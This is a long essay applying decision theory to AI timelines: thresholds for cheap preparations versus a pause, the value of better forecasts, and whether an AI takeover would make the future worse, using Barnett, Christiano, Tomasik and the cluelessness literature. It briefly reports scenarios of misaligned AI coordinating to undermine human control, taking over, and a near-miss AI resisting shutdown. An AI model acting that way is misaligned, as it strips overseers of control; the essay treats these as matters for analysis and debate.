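In a hypothetical example, a government could make inexpensive preparations by training inspectors, writing an emergency plan and keeping a line of communication open with Beijing. This would gain 39 if superintelligence comes and lose 1 if it doesn't. A long pause in AI research would gain 20 if superintelligence comes and lose 10 if it doesn't.

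| Act | G | L | Threshold | Value at 20% | Value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap preparation | 39 | 1 | 2.5% | +7 | +19 |
| Costly pause | 20 | 10 | 33% | −4 | +5 |

Someone who puts the probability at 20% and someone who puts it at 50% both support the preparation, because both estimates are far above its threshold of 2.5%. They disagree about the pause because its threshold, 33%, lies between their estimates.

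The formula works only if the act doesn't change p, but a pause is meant to change the chance that superintelligence arrives. Defining p as the probability that superintelligence would arrive before 2029 *if nobody paused* avoids this problem. Pausing cannot change that probability, and whatever the pause achieves by delaying or preventing arrival is counted in G. Kokotajlo's forecast already has this form.

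The other disagreement, over how AI would treat people, also affects G. Someone who expects the systems to be fairly kind sees less to gain from holding them back. If G for the pause is 5 instead of 20, the threshold rises from 33% to 67%, and that person should oppose the pause even at Kokotajlo's 50%. So Erdil and Kokotajlo might still disagree about pausing if they agreed on the forecast.

Objecting that a pause now is too early is also different from objecting to any pause. Voters and companies may tolerate only one pause, and one that ends in 2029 does little good if the danger comes in 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation. If that is his worry, his reason not to pause now is that it would rule out a better pause later, and he could accept all of Kokotajlo's case for slowing down once full automation was near.

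### When a better forecast is worth having

Thresholds also show when it would help to know more about arrival. Suppose a government puts the probability of arrival at 20% and can commission a study that will move its estimate to either 10% or 30%, with equal chances. The government will make the preparation and reject the pause whatever the result, so even an excellent study is worth nothing for these two decisions.

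Now suppose the study instead has a two-in-three chance of lowering the estimate to 10% and a one-in-three chance of raising it to 40%. At 40%, the pause is worth 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = +2, and the government would adopt it. The study is therefore worth a third of 2, or about 0.67, before subtracting its cost. Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. The study is still worth nothing for the decision about preparation. Even a perfect forecast would be worth only 4 for the government's decision about the pause, since it has a 20% chance of revealing an opportunity worth 20.

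Many real decisions are about how much to do, and these have no single threshold. Suppose a government that spends x on preparations gains 20√x if superintelligence comes and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability of superintelligence, the best amount to spend is 100p², which is 4 at 20% and 25 at 50%. The expected loss from acting on the wrong probability grows with the square of the error, so small errors do little harm. A government that acts on 20% when its evidence supports 22% loses 0.04. If its evidence supports 50%, it loses 9 of the 25 it could have expected to gain after costs.

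### Whether timelines matter

People who work on AI risk have argued for years about whether they spend too much time on forecasts. The best-known argument that they do is *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), which Miles Brundage wrote while working on policy at OpenAI. He thought forecasters had already done the most useful part by showing that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and that another survey was unlikely to persuade anyone who still doubted it.

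Brundage also thought that even an accurate forecast helps less than people expect. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues had been highly confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images. This did little to help them prepare, because somebody still had to examine each system as it appeared, coordinate with other organisations and win over people who had ignored the earlier forecasts. He thought the right actions would differ if AGI were one year away rather than 100, but that within a more reasonable range they were mostly the same: better risk assessment, serious regulation, basic safety research, and competent people in companies and governments.

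In the formula, many items on his list have a threshold near zero. Managing the risks of current AI systems well is worthwhile even if superintelligence never comes, so L may be zero or less. A better forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to do such things. But this claim covers only the acts on his list, which doesn't include a pause. Brundage wrote that he would reconsider if someone showed him realistic cases in which different timelines, within a reasonable range, led to substantially different policies. Erdil and Kokotajlo may be such a case, although it isn't a clean one because they also disagree about how AI would treat people.

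He later changed his mind for another reason: he came to think that most policymakers will not act unless they see a situation as urgent, and gave the many pandemic warnings before COVID as an example. This fits the arithmetic too. If a minister puts the chance of superintelligence at 1%, that is too low to justify even the cheap preparation. A credible forecast that raises the minister's estimate to 10% changes the decision, though the forecasters learn nothing new from it.

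The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, takes a harder line than Brundage. This writer argues that people have known for at least two years that the risk is too high and too close, and that a good policy shouldn't depend on each new forecast. The same writer describes people who drop a promising project because it would peak in 2029, then spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse. They are treating the median date as a deadline, a mistake they could avoid by planning for a range of dates.

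The claim about pausing is more doubtful. Suppose a pause does 20 units of good if superintelligence would otherwise come. At Erdil's 20% probability, the pause is worthwhile only if it does less than 5 units of harm when superintelligence would not have come. So whether a pause is a good idea "on any timeline" depends on how much harm it would do, and people disagree about this at least as much as about dates.

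Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. She also thinks a pause is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about such a good technology. She compares this worry to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put it out in case you can never get warm again. If she is right and L is only 1, the pause in the example has a threshold of about 5%.

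Later the same month, wolajacy (2026) took the opposite view in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. In the short run, wolajacy argues, AI progress depends on a rush of investment, which depends on market sentiment. A pause would stop the rush and probably bring an AI winter, a long period with little funding, after which progress would rely on slow improvements in chips. Since wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, this would make a pause very harmful.

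If L is 60, the threshold is 75%, which may be above even Kokotajlo's "more than 50%", depending on how much more he means. But wolajacy's argument could also lower G. If superintelligence is close and a pause now would mean that people never build it, any good it would have done is also lost, and that loss must be subtracted from G's value of 20. If G falls below zero, the pause is a mistake whatever the probability of superintelligence.

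### The median and the next three years

Ryan Greenblatt thinks most plans depend little on whether someone's median date is six or 15 years away. But if the chance that AI fully automates AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%, he thinks that should potentially change strategy substantially.

This is sound because people can agree on the chance of early arrival and still disagree on the median date. Suppose Hana and Ivo both give a 10% chance to arrival before 2029, but Hana's median is 2032 and Ivo's is 2041. A government deciding whether to pause in 2027 needs the 10% and can ignore the nine years between the medians. The medians would matter more to someone planning a power station or a doctorate.

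Greenblatt's 20% and 50% are almost exactly Erdil's and Kokotajlo's figures, although the events differ slightly. So Greenblatt thinks the gap is important, while Erdil and Kokotajlo think it is modest. Both judgments can be right, because the gap doesn't matter for preparations that require little sacrifice but may determine whether a pause is justified.

Greenblatt also points out that someone who expects a single large discovery to produce superintelligence very suddenly might never be more than 25% confident that it is less than two years away until it is too late to do anything. In that case, a government that waited for a confident forecast would wait too long, so it would have to act on a probability of 25% or less.

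Even the claim about medians has exceptions. One advocate of reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology to help parents have more intelligent children, reports that funders turned it down because they thought AGI was coming too soon. The children would need about two decades to grow up, after which, the advocate hopes, some of them could work out how to keep AI under control. If funders gave AGI a 90% chance within 20 years, the work would have only a 10% chance of having enough time to succeed. If they gave AGI a 40% chance, that would rise to 60%. Suppose the work costs 1 and is worth 5 if there is time for it. Its expected net value is then −0.5 in the first case and +2 in the second. It is worth funding when the probability of AGI within 20 years is *below* 80%, as one would expect of a project that takes a long time.

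A critic replied that more intelligent people might build AGI faster, or still fail to align it. If that is correct, the 5 might be close to zero or negative, and the funders were right to refuse whatever the date.

An alignment researcher who agreed with much of Brundage's post made a similar point about smaller choices. The researcher would work on different technical problems if they believed the deadline was five years away, and perhaps a quarter to a half of safety researchers are in the same position. So forecasts are most useful to people whose projects take years and whose decisions would change at some point within the range that forecasters dispute. A campaigner with one policy to promote, or an official who has only cheap measures available, doesn't need the next updated forecast.

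### When the forecast changes what works

So far, G and L have stayed fixed while p changed, but Smith's reasoning shows why G may change too. He doubts that how near an intelligence explosion is is the right thing to argue about, and he argues that an explosion would outpace human alignment research. If so, the probability of an explosion affects how well a policy works as well as how much is at stake.

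Suppose superintelligence is certain to come, either gradually or through an intelligence explosion. A human alignment research programme uses resources worth 5 on the scale of ±100. If superintelligence comes gradually, the programme raises the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points, worth 20. If there is an explosion, the researchers cannot keep up, and the gain is only one point, worth 2. If the probability of an explosion is e, the programme's net value is 2e + 20(1 − e) − 5.

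That is +11.4 if e is 20%, +6 if it is 50%, and −1.2 if it is 90%. The case for the research weakens as the explosion becomes more likely, even though arrival is certain and a catastrophe is equally bad in all three cases. Someone who knew only that dramatic progress was likely might have concluded the opposite and spent more on the research.

The research programme could adapt by handing work to AI systems. Aschenbrenner wants somewhat superhuman systems to do most of the alignment work, and Patel reports that Christiano, who thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, has a similar hope. If people can safely hand the research over to such systems, an explosion would speed up alignment along with everything else, and the gain might be well above 2. So the higher forecast weakens the case for research only when combined with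 a view about whether humans or AI systems will do it.

### Karnofsky's call to vigilance

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that a high probability of superintelligent AI obliges us at least to pay attention, because it would be strange to hear that something so powerful is probably coming and ignore it.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, reached roughly this position at the end of a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He estimated a more than 10% chance that people would develop transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. In *Call to Vigilance* (2021), he wrote that he felt "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance", rather than making the usual call to action. He advised readers to take whatever robustly good actions they could, and otherwise to get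 into a better position to act later by learning about AI and policy, moving towards a relevant career and meeting others with the same concerns.

Karnofsky hesitated because he saw two ways of looking at the problem, which he had described in the previous essay, Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?* In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from building powerful AI too fast, so countries should cooperate and companies should slow down. The "competition" frame focuses on who builds it first, so it favours helping the right country or company to hurry. Karnofsky observed that people in one frame often consider the actions recommended by the other harmful. He took both seriously, but feared that competition would get too much weight, because people find it exciting to help the good guys win and are overconfident about who the good guys are.

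Karnofsky could not choose between the two frames from his forecast alone, because he thought the choice depended partly on how hard it is to align AI. He cited an informal survey, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some put the danger from alignment problems below 5% and others above 95%. Yudkowsky and Aschenbrenner later disagreed along much the same lines, though they started from equally confident forecasts.

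### Whether attention follows from the probability

Suppose Ana does not know whether caution or competition is right, and gives each an even chance. If superintelligence comes, backing the right one is worth +10 and backing the wrong one −10. If it never comes, either choice is worth 0. Without more information, her choice is worth 0 on average. An investigation would tell her which is right but subtract 1 from the result, so it is worth 10p − 1, where p is the probability of superintelligence. This is better than choosing without investigating whether p is 80% (+7) or 20% (+1).

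But if Ana's support has only a hundredth of that effect, the investigation is worth 0.1p − 1, which is negative even if superintelligence is certain. The result is the same if her influence is unchanged but the stakes are a hundred times smaller. How much attention is justified therefore depends on the probability multiplied by the stakes and the influence, minus whatever is given up to investigate. A low probability can therefore justify a lot of attention, as Good pointed out in 1970. A high one may justify none if the stakes or the influence are small. Few people have a duty to investigate the record for the largest pizza, for example, even though somebody will almost certainly break it.

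A defender of vigilance can reply that the pizza is an unfair comparison, because it is hard to think of values on which the arrival of superintelligence would make no difference. Even someone who cares only about goats in Texas would want to look into it. This seems right, so the forecast nearly establishes the premise about stakes. Someone who learns that the chance is 80% may not know whether to be glad or afraid, but has good reason to think that a lot is at stake.

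Influence cannot be assumed in the same way. Karnofsky recognised this when he wrote that people living now could affect huge numbers of others *if* they could make enough sense of the situation to find helpful actions. It is easy to accept that a government or an AI company has such influence, but less obvious that a retired bus driver does. She does have a vote, though, and what she learns may help other people decide.

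### Keeping options open

Vigilance also means not committing too early, which is sensible only while the risk of waiting is low enough. Suppose a government is 70% confident that caution is right, and that the right policy is worth +10 and the wrong one −10. Acting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4. If the government waits a year, it will learn the answer, but with probability d superintelligence will arrive first and neither policy will have any effect. Waiting is worth 10(1 − d), which is more than 4 as long as d is below 60%.

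For Kokotajlo, d might be about 50%, if full automation of AI research in 2027 would make it too late to act. Erdil's 20% over three years gives a d of about 7% a year. Waiting is therefore worth 5 by Kokotajlo's estimate and 9.3 by Erdil's. Both values are higher than the value of acting now, so both should wait. If the government is already 90% confident, acting now is worth 8, so Kokotajlo should act now, while Erdil should still wait.

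This assumes that the year brings an answer. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan agrees he is assuming that if his more relaxed view of AI were wrong, there would be a clear warning sign before it was too late. The person he is talking with is less sure, because powerful misaligned systems might coordinate to undermine human control, and people could then no longer rely on some AI systems to keep others in check. If the year has only a one-in-four chance of settling the matter, and otherwise leaves the government at 90%, waiting is worth 0.93 × (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 8) = 7.9 by Erdil's estimate. That is slightly less than 8, so Erdil should act now too.

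Several recent writers on American strategy agree with Karnofsky about keeping options open. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a paper from the research organisation RAND proposing a strategy called "Freedom of Action". Because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go, the paper recommends funding safety research, ways to verify future agreements, and "break-glass" plans for a crisis now. Two other RAND reports have a similar aim. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six types of strategy and look for "no-regret steps" to start with. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, reject both winning the race and restricting its pace, and want the United States to become resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes.

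Such proposals aim for robust acts, which are better than the alternatives across all the outcomes and probabilities taken seriously. In the simple case, an act's threshold must be below the lowest probability that anyone reasonable holds. The cheap preparation is robust between Erdil's 10% and Kokotajlo's 50%, but someone who puts the probability at 1% should reject it. The harder condition is that G must also stay positive under every serious view of how things would go. For example, resilience that takes ten years to build gains little if Kokotajlo is right about 2027.

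Karnofsky's list of robust actions includes alignment research, research into the open questions, and building a community of people who take the subject seriously. Each could do harm. Alignment research can backfire, and a community that publicizes powerful AI may inspire someone to build it. These actions are probably good bets, but calling them robust is a judgment about their effects.

An act that makes sense under a wide range of forecasts can also depend on values that not everyone shares. According to Clark, the aims of the Freedom of Action strategy include securing America's geopolitical advantage as well as humanity's survival. A consequentialist who counts everyone's welfare equally would want to know why American advantage makes the world better, and a reader in Beijing might see some of the "options" the strategy preserves as threats.

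## Would preventing an AI takeover make the future better? Disputed values and vague credences

A strategist in Washington and a reader in Beijing may disagree about whether an American advantage is good, but both probably want humans to stay in control of AI. Most of the advice so far assumes that an AI takeover would be a catastrophe. It clearly would be for the people it killed, but it is harder to say whether it would make the whole future worse. Some writers who count every future life doubt that anybody knows.

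### An asteroid and an AI

The usual view applies Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste to AI. It holds that a takeover would destroy nearly all future value, so making one even slightly less likely is worth a long delay. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, the researcher Matthew Barnett objects that this treats AI like an asteroid, which would leave no civilisation behind if it killed everyone. An AI that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxy, and if the minds it created had good lives, much of the value would still exist.

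Suppose Fay, who counts everyone who might ever live, values a future under human control at +100 and an empty one at 0. If a future under AI control is also worth 0, moving one percentage point of probability from takeover to human control raises expected value by 1. If the AI's future is worth 90, the same shift raises it by only 0.1, and if it is worth 120, the shift lowers it by 0.2. Safety research that succeeds in making a takeover less likely could therefore do harm by Fay's standard.

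### Christiano on good successors

In a 2018 post, which *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* discusses at length, Paul Christiano disagreed with people who feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thought this feeling came from comparing AI to our children, when comparing it to our companies would be just as accurate. He imagined an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit.

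But Christiano thought that some unaligned AIs might have value. He described a plan, which he admitted was implausible, in which people simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, check whether its members seem nice, and, if they do, hand them the real world. Nobody would have designed these successors to share our goals, yet he thought we might have good reason to let them take over, partly because we would want the same treatment in their place. His best guess was that the highest-impact question in moral philosophy is which AIs would make good successors.

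His view assumes that an AI's preferences matter much more than its experiences. He argued that if the AI does not want good lives to exist, few will exist, because nobody will be trying to create them. One reader replied that the simulated civilisation appeals to us only because its values would resemble ours, so it is aligned in every way that matters. This seems right, but it does not settle the practical question of whether the values AI developers produce by mistake would be closer to the nice civilisation's or to PepsiCo's.

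### Barnett's case for near-neutrality

Barnett is less worried about those mistakes. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argues that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare regardless of who enjoys it, has only weak reasons to prefer human control.

He thinks AIs with their own goals would probably be conscious. Octopuses and humans seem to have evolved consciousness separately, since their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. This suggests that consciousness may arise in any sufficiently complex mind. A conscious AI could enjoy making paperclips much as a person enjoys owning a luxury watch. He also expects AIs that learn from human writing to pick up human concepts of value, even if they don't share our exact preferences.

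Humans are not very utilitarian. Few want to fill the universe with happy beings, and they breed other conscious creatures mostly for food. Barnett expects people with an obedient superintelligence to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. He therefore sees no strong reason to think that human control would produce more welfare than AI control, and he considers the value of alignment research roughly neutral on the total view.

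He still supports that research for the sake of people alive now, who don't want AI to kill them. But he opposes a long pause because they would miss out on better medicine. He thinks many supporters of a pause actually want to preserve the human species for its own sake rather than for anyone's welfare, and he rejects this as a prejudice in favour of one species.

A commenter called Rohin answered with a simple model. There are a million possible values, and humans hold a random 1,000 of them, including yours, giving each equal weight. An aligned AI gives your value a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds some other random set of S values. The chance that yours is among them is S in a million, and if it is, it gets a weight of 1/S, so its expected weight is one in a million whatever S is. In this model, an aligned AI is a thousand times better by your standard in expectation, even though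 most humans don't share your value.

Barnett's point about training data suggests that an unaligned AI's values would not be entirely random. Suppose the AI keeps 500 of the 1,000 human values and replaces the other 500 at random. The expected weight of your value is then about 1 in 2,000, and human control is only twice as good. Barnett also suggests that an AI civilisation might have a far larger population than a small, rich human one. If that made the AI civilisation's future more than twice as valuable per unit of weight, AI control would be better.

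Ryan Greenblatt thinks this focus on ordinary consumption is a mistake, because people who deliberately try to create good lives could produce vastly more welfare from the same resources. If altruists control 1% of resources and produce 1,000 times as much welfare per unit as everyone else, they account for about 91% of all welfare. The important question is then whether humans or AIs would include more such altruists. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to move towards values like his own as they reflect, and expects this less of AIs. Barnett replied that happiness counts the same whether someone creates it for themselves or for others. That is true on the total view, but it doesn't address Greenblatt's claim about how much happiness each group would create.

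Barnett also asked why the worry about changing values doesn't apply to our grandchildren. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, so it could disappear again without any AI. Rohin accepted that a future generation devoted to war and slavery would be very bad, but expected to have more in common with future humans than with unaligned AIs.

### Keeping the decision open

Another commenter argued that even someone who thinks alignment is neutral should want humans to keep control for now. If AIs turn out to deserve the future, people can still hand it over later, but they could hardly take it back from an AI.

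Suppose a future under AI control is equally likely to be worth 200 or 0, while one under human control is worth 90. Handing over control now is worth 100 on average, which is more than 90. But if people first find out which future the AI would bring, and hand over control only if it is the one worth 200, waiting is worth 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 90 = 145.

Barnett answers that waiting isn't neutral, because people alive now would die in the meantime, and that it favours whatever humans happen to value. Greenblatt added that the option is worth having only if humanity would use it reasonably. If people act on what they learn with probability a, and otherwise keep control whatever they learn, waiting is worth 90 + 55a, which is more than 100 when a is above about 18%. On these figures, someone could be quite pessimistic about human wisdom and still prefer to wait.

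The 90 is also somewhat uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, rejects the common view that everything depends on whether AI is aligned. Someone could use an obedient superintelligence to seize power, for example, or governments could deny all rights to digital minds that suffer. Preventing an AI takeover would leave these dangers in place.

### Would humans or AI cause more suffering?

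Those dangers matter especially to people who care more about preventing suffering than creating happiness. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use the term "suffering risks" for outcomes with severe suffering on an astronomical scale. They suggest that an AI indifferent to suffering might build vast numbers of worker programs that feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to guide their behaviour.

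In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2014) is unsure whether this is a reason to keep humans in charge, even though humans have empathy. The essay, hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, includes two lists of what he calls made-up estimates of expected suffering, in arbitrary units.

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | AI with human values |
|---|---|---|
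| Worker programs and other subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | not listed |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | not listed | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | not listed | −15 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | not listed | −3.2 |
| Ways to create more universe | −100 | −70 |
| Unknown ways to reduce suffering | not listed | +50 |
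| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

In Tomasik's estimate, human control is slightly worse than AI control, mainly because humans would want to run many more simulations of conscious beings. Some of these might be violent games with characters that really suffer. But if the ways humans discovered to reduce suffering were worth 70 instead of 50, human control would be slightly better. Tomasik says that his analysis has "huge error bars" and that considerations he left out might outweigh everything else.

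Tomasik also worries about an AI whose designers almost succeed in giving it human values. An AI with random goals would have little reason to create anything like a human, but a near miss might create billions of simulated people with some flaw that drives them mad, and then resist being switched off. The risk of this could be highest when safety research has advanced far enough to get close to human values but not far enough to keep humans in control. Tomasik still doesn't conclude that people should neglect safety. He suggests that those who want to reduce suffering could work on AI designs that would cause less of it if humans lost control.

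The best reply to him is probably that humans can notice suffering and decide to stop it, and that the +50 undervalues this. Nobody has evidence to settle whether the right figure is 50, 70 or 500.

### When nobody can see the consequences

This kind of ignorance is an old problem for consequentialists. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we have almost no idea what the total consequences of our acts will be. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates the problem with the story of Johann Kühberger, a priest who said that as a boy he had saved another boy, reportedly Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

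Ordinary acts have equally distant effects. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, imagines helping an old lady across the road. This delays a few other people by seconds, which changes when some couples conceive and therefore which children are born, and those children will affect others for thousands of years. The good and bad effects probably don't cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their total will typically be about 80 away from zero, far more than the +1 of helping the old lady.

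Greaves nevertheless calls this *simple* cluelessness and thinks it harmless. Helping the old lady might lead to a dictator in the next century, but so might not helping her, and we have no reason to think one is more likely to do so than the other. The distant effects, however large, therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping.

Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to give equal probabilities to claims when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can lead to contradictions. If you know only that a book has a cover of a single colour, red seems to have a probability of one half when the choices are "red" and "not red", but one tenth when there are ten colours to choose from. Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle needs limits. Most of us apply it to a coin we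 know nothing about, and medical statistics depend on similar assumptions. (A 2019 discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.)

She considers *complex* cluelessness much more troubling. It arises when there are specific reasons to expect one act to have better distant effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, malaria nets save children's lives but also affect population size. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and these arguments are not symmetrical.

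Hastening superintelligence also has this structure, since it could bring cures sooner but leave less time for safety research. If Barnett and Tomasik are right, preventing a takeover may have it as well. Jeffrey's rule can't fill the gap, because it averages over the ways an event could happen and requires a weight for each.

### The same 80% with a vague chance of success

Greaves suggests that a rational person in such a case might have an imprecise credence, a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose Ana knows that the probability of superintelligence arriving is exactly 0.8. A good outcome is again worth +100, a bad one −100, and a world without superintelligence 0. But she can only say that q, the chance that arrival goes well, lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

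Arrival is then worth 100q − 100(1 − q) = 200q − 100, which ranges from −40 to +40. The table shows the expected value of three policies.

| Policy | Chance of arrival | If q = 0.3 | If q = 0.5 | If q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.75 | −30 | 0 | +30 |
| Do nothing | 0.80 | −32 | 0 | +32 |
| Hasten | 0.85 | −34 | 0 | +34 |

Compared with doing nothing, hastening is worth −2 at one end of the range and +2 at the other. A perfectly precise arrival forecast doesn't help, because the baseline probability cancels out of the comparison when a policy changes only the chance of arrival.

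What Ana should do depends on her decision rule. Under the maximality rule, which Mogensen finds plausible, one act is better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every probability in the range. None of these three policies beats another, so she may choose any of them. However, they are not equally good. If hastening and doing nothing were equally good, adding a sure benefit of 0.5 to hastening would make it better, but it would still be worse than doing nothing at q = 0.3 and better at q = 0.7. Mogensen uses the same reasoning to argue that someone who only wants to do the most good need not prefer malaria nets to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, or the reverse.

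Greaves considers a stricter rule, which forbids an act if any probability in the range favours another. This rule forbids slowing down, hastening and doing nothing, so whatever Ana does is wrong. On another version, it is indeterminate whether she may hasten. Greaves finds this version the most promising account of why such choices feel so uncomfortable, because Ana has to choose even though it is indeterminate what she may do.

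A cautious person might instead pick the act with the best worst case. That means slowing down, since −30 is better than −32 or −34, and a ban that brought the chance of arrival to zero would be better still. But this rule depends only on the bottom of the range. If q lay between 0.49 and 0.95, arrival would be worth between −2 and +90, and someone following the rule would still choose a ban.

Finally, Ana could pick a single value for q. Hastening is worth +0.5 at q = 0.55, 0 at q = 0.5, and −0.5 at q = 0.45, so she could get clear advice, but it would depend on which value she picked.

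Some choices are clear even though q is vague. The safety project from the start of the report, which raises q by two percentage points, is worth +2.2 whether q starts at 0.3 or 0.7, so it is better than doing nothing under all of the decision rules above. But if the project's effect is also vague, and it might lower q by two points instead, its value ranges from −4.2 to +2.2 and the rules no longer all favor it.

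### Must Ana settle on one number?

Many people think Ana's mistake was to accept a range. According to Greaves, a sceptic would say that rational people settle on a credence, by whatever means, and then maximise expected value. Mogensen calls this the "Naïve Response" because he thinks it understates our ignorance.

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) defends calculating with precise credences. A precise credence can still be fragile, meaning that another hour's thought might change it a lot. On this view, Ana could put q at 0.5 and expect to change her mind often, and her discomfort would be a reason to investigate further rather than give up the number.

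Lewis also argues that people like us make better decisions this way. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who defends imprecision, replies in *Cluelessness* (2026) that this argument is circular, because judging which method does better on average requires knowing how common each kind of decision is, and that already requires precise probabilities. *The Learning Trap*, a 2026 essay, tries to move past the exchange of intuitions by simulating agents with precise and imprecise beliefs. Simulations can show how the two methods behave in a given environment, but someone still has to choose one that resembles the far future.

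Another argument is that people with incomplete preferences can make a series of permitted choices that is certain to leave them worse off. Suppose a government plans to hasten superintelligence. The maximality rule permits it to switch to a slowdown, and then to switch back at a loss of 0.5, because hastening is still better than a slowdown if q = 0.7. The government ends up with its original plan and 0.5 less. DiGiovanni replies that this works only if the government must ignore its past choices, since a government that remembers where it started can refuse to switch back.

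Ana has to do something, and whatever she does is a bet. But she can act without having any reason to think her choice is better, just as a person can when choosing between two unmarked doors.

### Setting the unclear effects aside

Ana might keep the range but ignore the effects that cause it, an approach called bracketing. For example, a donor could set aside the effects of malaria nets on population, count the lives they save, and conclude that buying nets is good. DiGiovanni observes that someone who reasons this way should arguably prioritize causes with near-term benefits.

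The difficulty is deciding which effects to group together. Suppose a policy changes welfare in one region by an unknown amount x, anywhere from −10 to +10, and in another region by −x − 1. Neither effect has a clear sign on its own, so Ana would set both aside and call the policy neutral, even though they add up to a certain loss of 1. Bracketing needs a principle for combining such effects, and it isn't obvious what that principle should be. One proposal is to start from the effects on each individual person.

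### Learning more and keeping options open

It seems that Ana could try to learn more. If a study could tell her whether arrival would go well, she could hasten it by five points in the good case or slow it by five points in the bad case, gaining 0.05 × 100 = 5 either way. If the study uses resources worth 1, its net value is 4 for every q from 0.3 to 0.7, more than she could gain by hastening arrival now. The study can therefore be clearly worthwhile even when it is unclear whether she should hasten or slow arrival.

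This assumes that the study does nothing else. If its findings also helped a reckless laboratory and raised the chance of arrival by 15 points, that would add between −6 and +6 to the study's value, for a total between −2 and +10. DiGiovanni has a similar doubt about saving money and leaving decisions to later generations, because we can't tell how they would use what we leave them. But the objection is weaker against some investigations than others. A philosopher who reads about octopus consciousness is unlikely to change the date of superintelligence by much, although she may not learn much about AI either.

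### Outcomes nobody has thought of

So far Ana has known what could happen and been unsure only how likely it was. DiGiovanni thinks her real position is worse, because she has never thought of some possible outcomes and describes others too coarsely to evaluate them. He calls this unawareness. The description "AI takes over", for instance, covers both the automated PepsiCo and the nice simulated civilisation.

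DiGiovanni's argument has three premises. First, to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need some reason to think that an ideal version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would rank it higher. Second, we have no such reason if our picture of the consequences is too coarse. Third, our picture of the consequences of any two acts, over the whole future of the cosmos, is too coarse. He concludes that impartial concern for everyone gives us no reason to prefer any act to any other. In DiGiovanni (2025), *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, he applies this even to efforts to reduce the risk from AI.

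Suppose Ana gives 90% probability to futures she can describe, in which the safety project is worth +2.2, and 10% to futures she can't. If the project could be worth anything from −50 to +50 in the futures she can't describe, its expected value ranges from about −3 to +7. The project is clearly worthwhile only if she can rule out an average value below about −20 in those futures.

One answer is that unknown effects cancel out, as in Greaves's simple cases. DiGiovanni replies that the symmetry breaks as soon as we discover one of these effects, because we learn something from each discovery about what else we may have missed. He points to a history of discoveries that reversed people's views of what does good. A commenter, Robi Rahman, welcomes this history as evidence that should simply improve our estimates. DiGiovanni answers that the evidence supports conflicting conclusions and that nobody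 knows how to weigh it.

Lewis answers that our guesses need to be only slightly better than chance. If Ana picks the better act 51% of the time, and the stakes are 100 either way, each choice is worth +2 on average. Forecasters do better than chance on hard questions about geopolitics, so perhaps Ana does too on even harder ones. But forecasters learn within months whether they were right, and nobody has ever checked a forecast about the next million years, so Ana could just as well be right 49% of the time.

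Others reply that some acts are so obviously better than others that one of the argument's premises must be false, even if we can't tell which. This is persuasive for an act like torturing a stranger for fun. DiGiovanni can agree that nobody should do that, since he thinks honesty, compassion and other values still guide us when impartial concern does not. He denies only that we can tell the torture would have worse consequences overall. A strict consequentialist would find that denial much harder to accept, having no other values to rely on.

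In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and time, held a competition for criticisms of the argument. PhilEvents' *CFP* advertised a prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive criticism. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026) reports that the competition received 76 essays, and that the judges gave first prize to Elliott Thornley but withheld the large prize because no essay had changed their minds significantly. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton. Since DiGiovanni was judging criticism of his own argument, the result is only weak evidence that no good answer exists.

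### Is superintelligence a special case?

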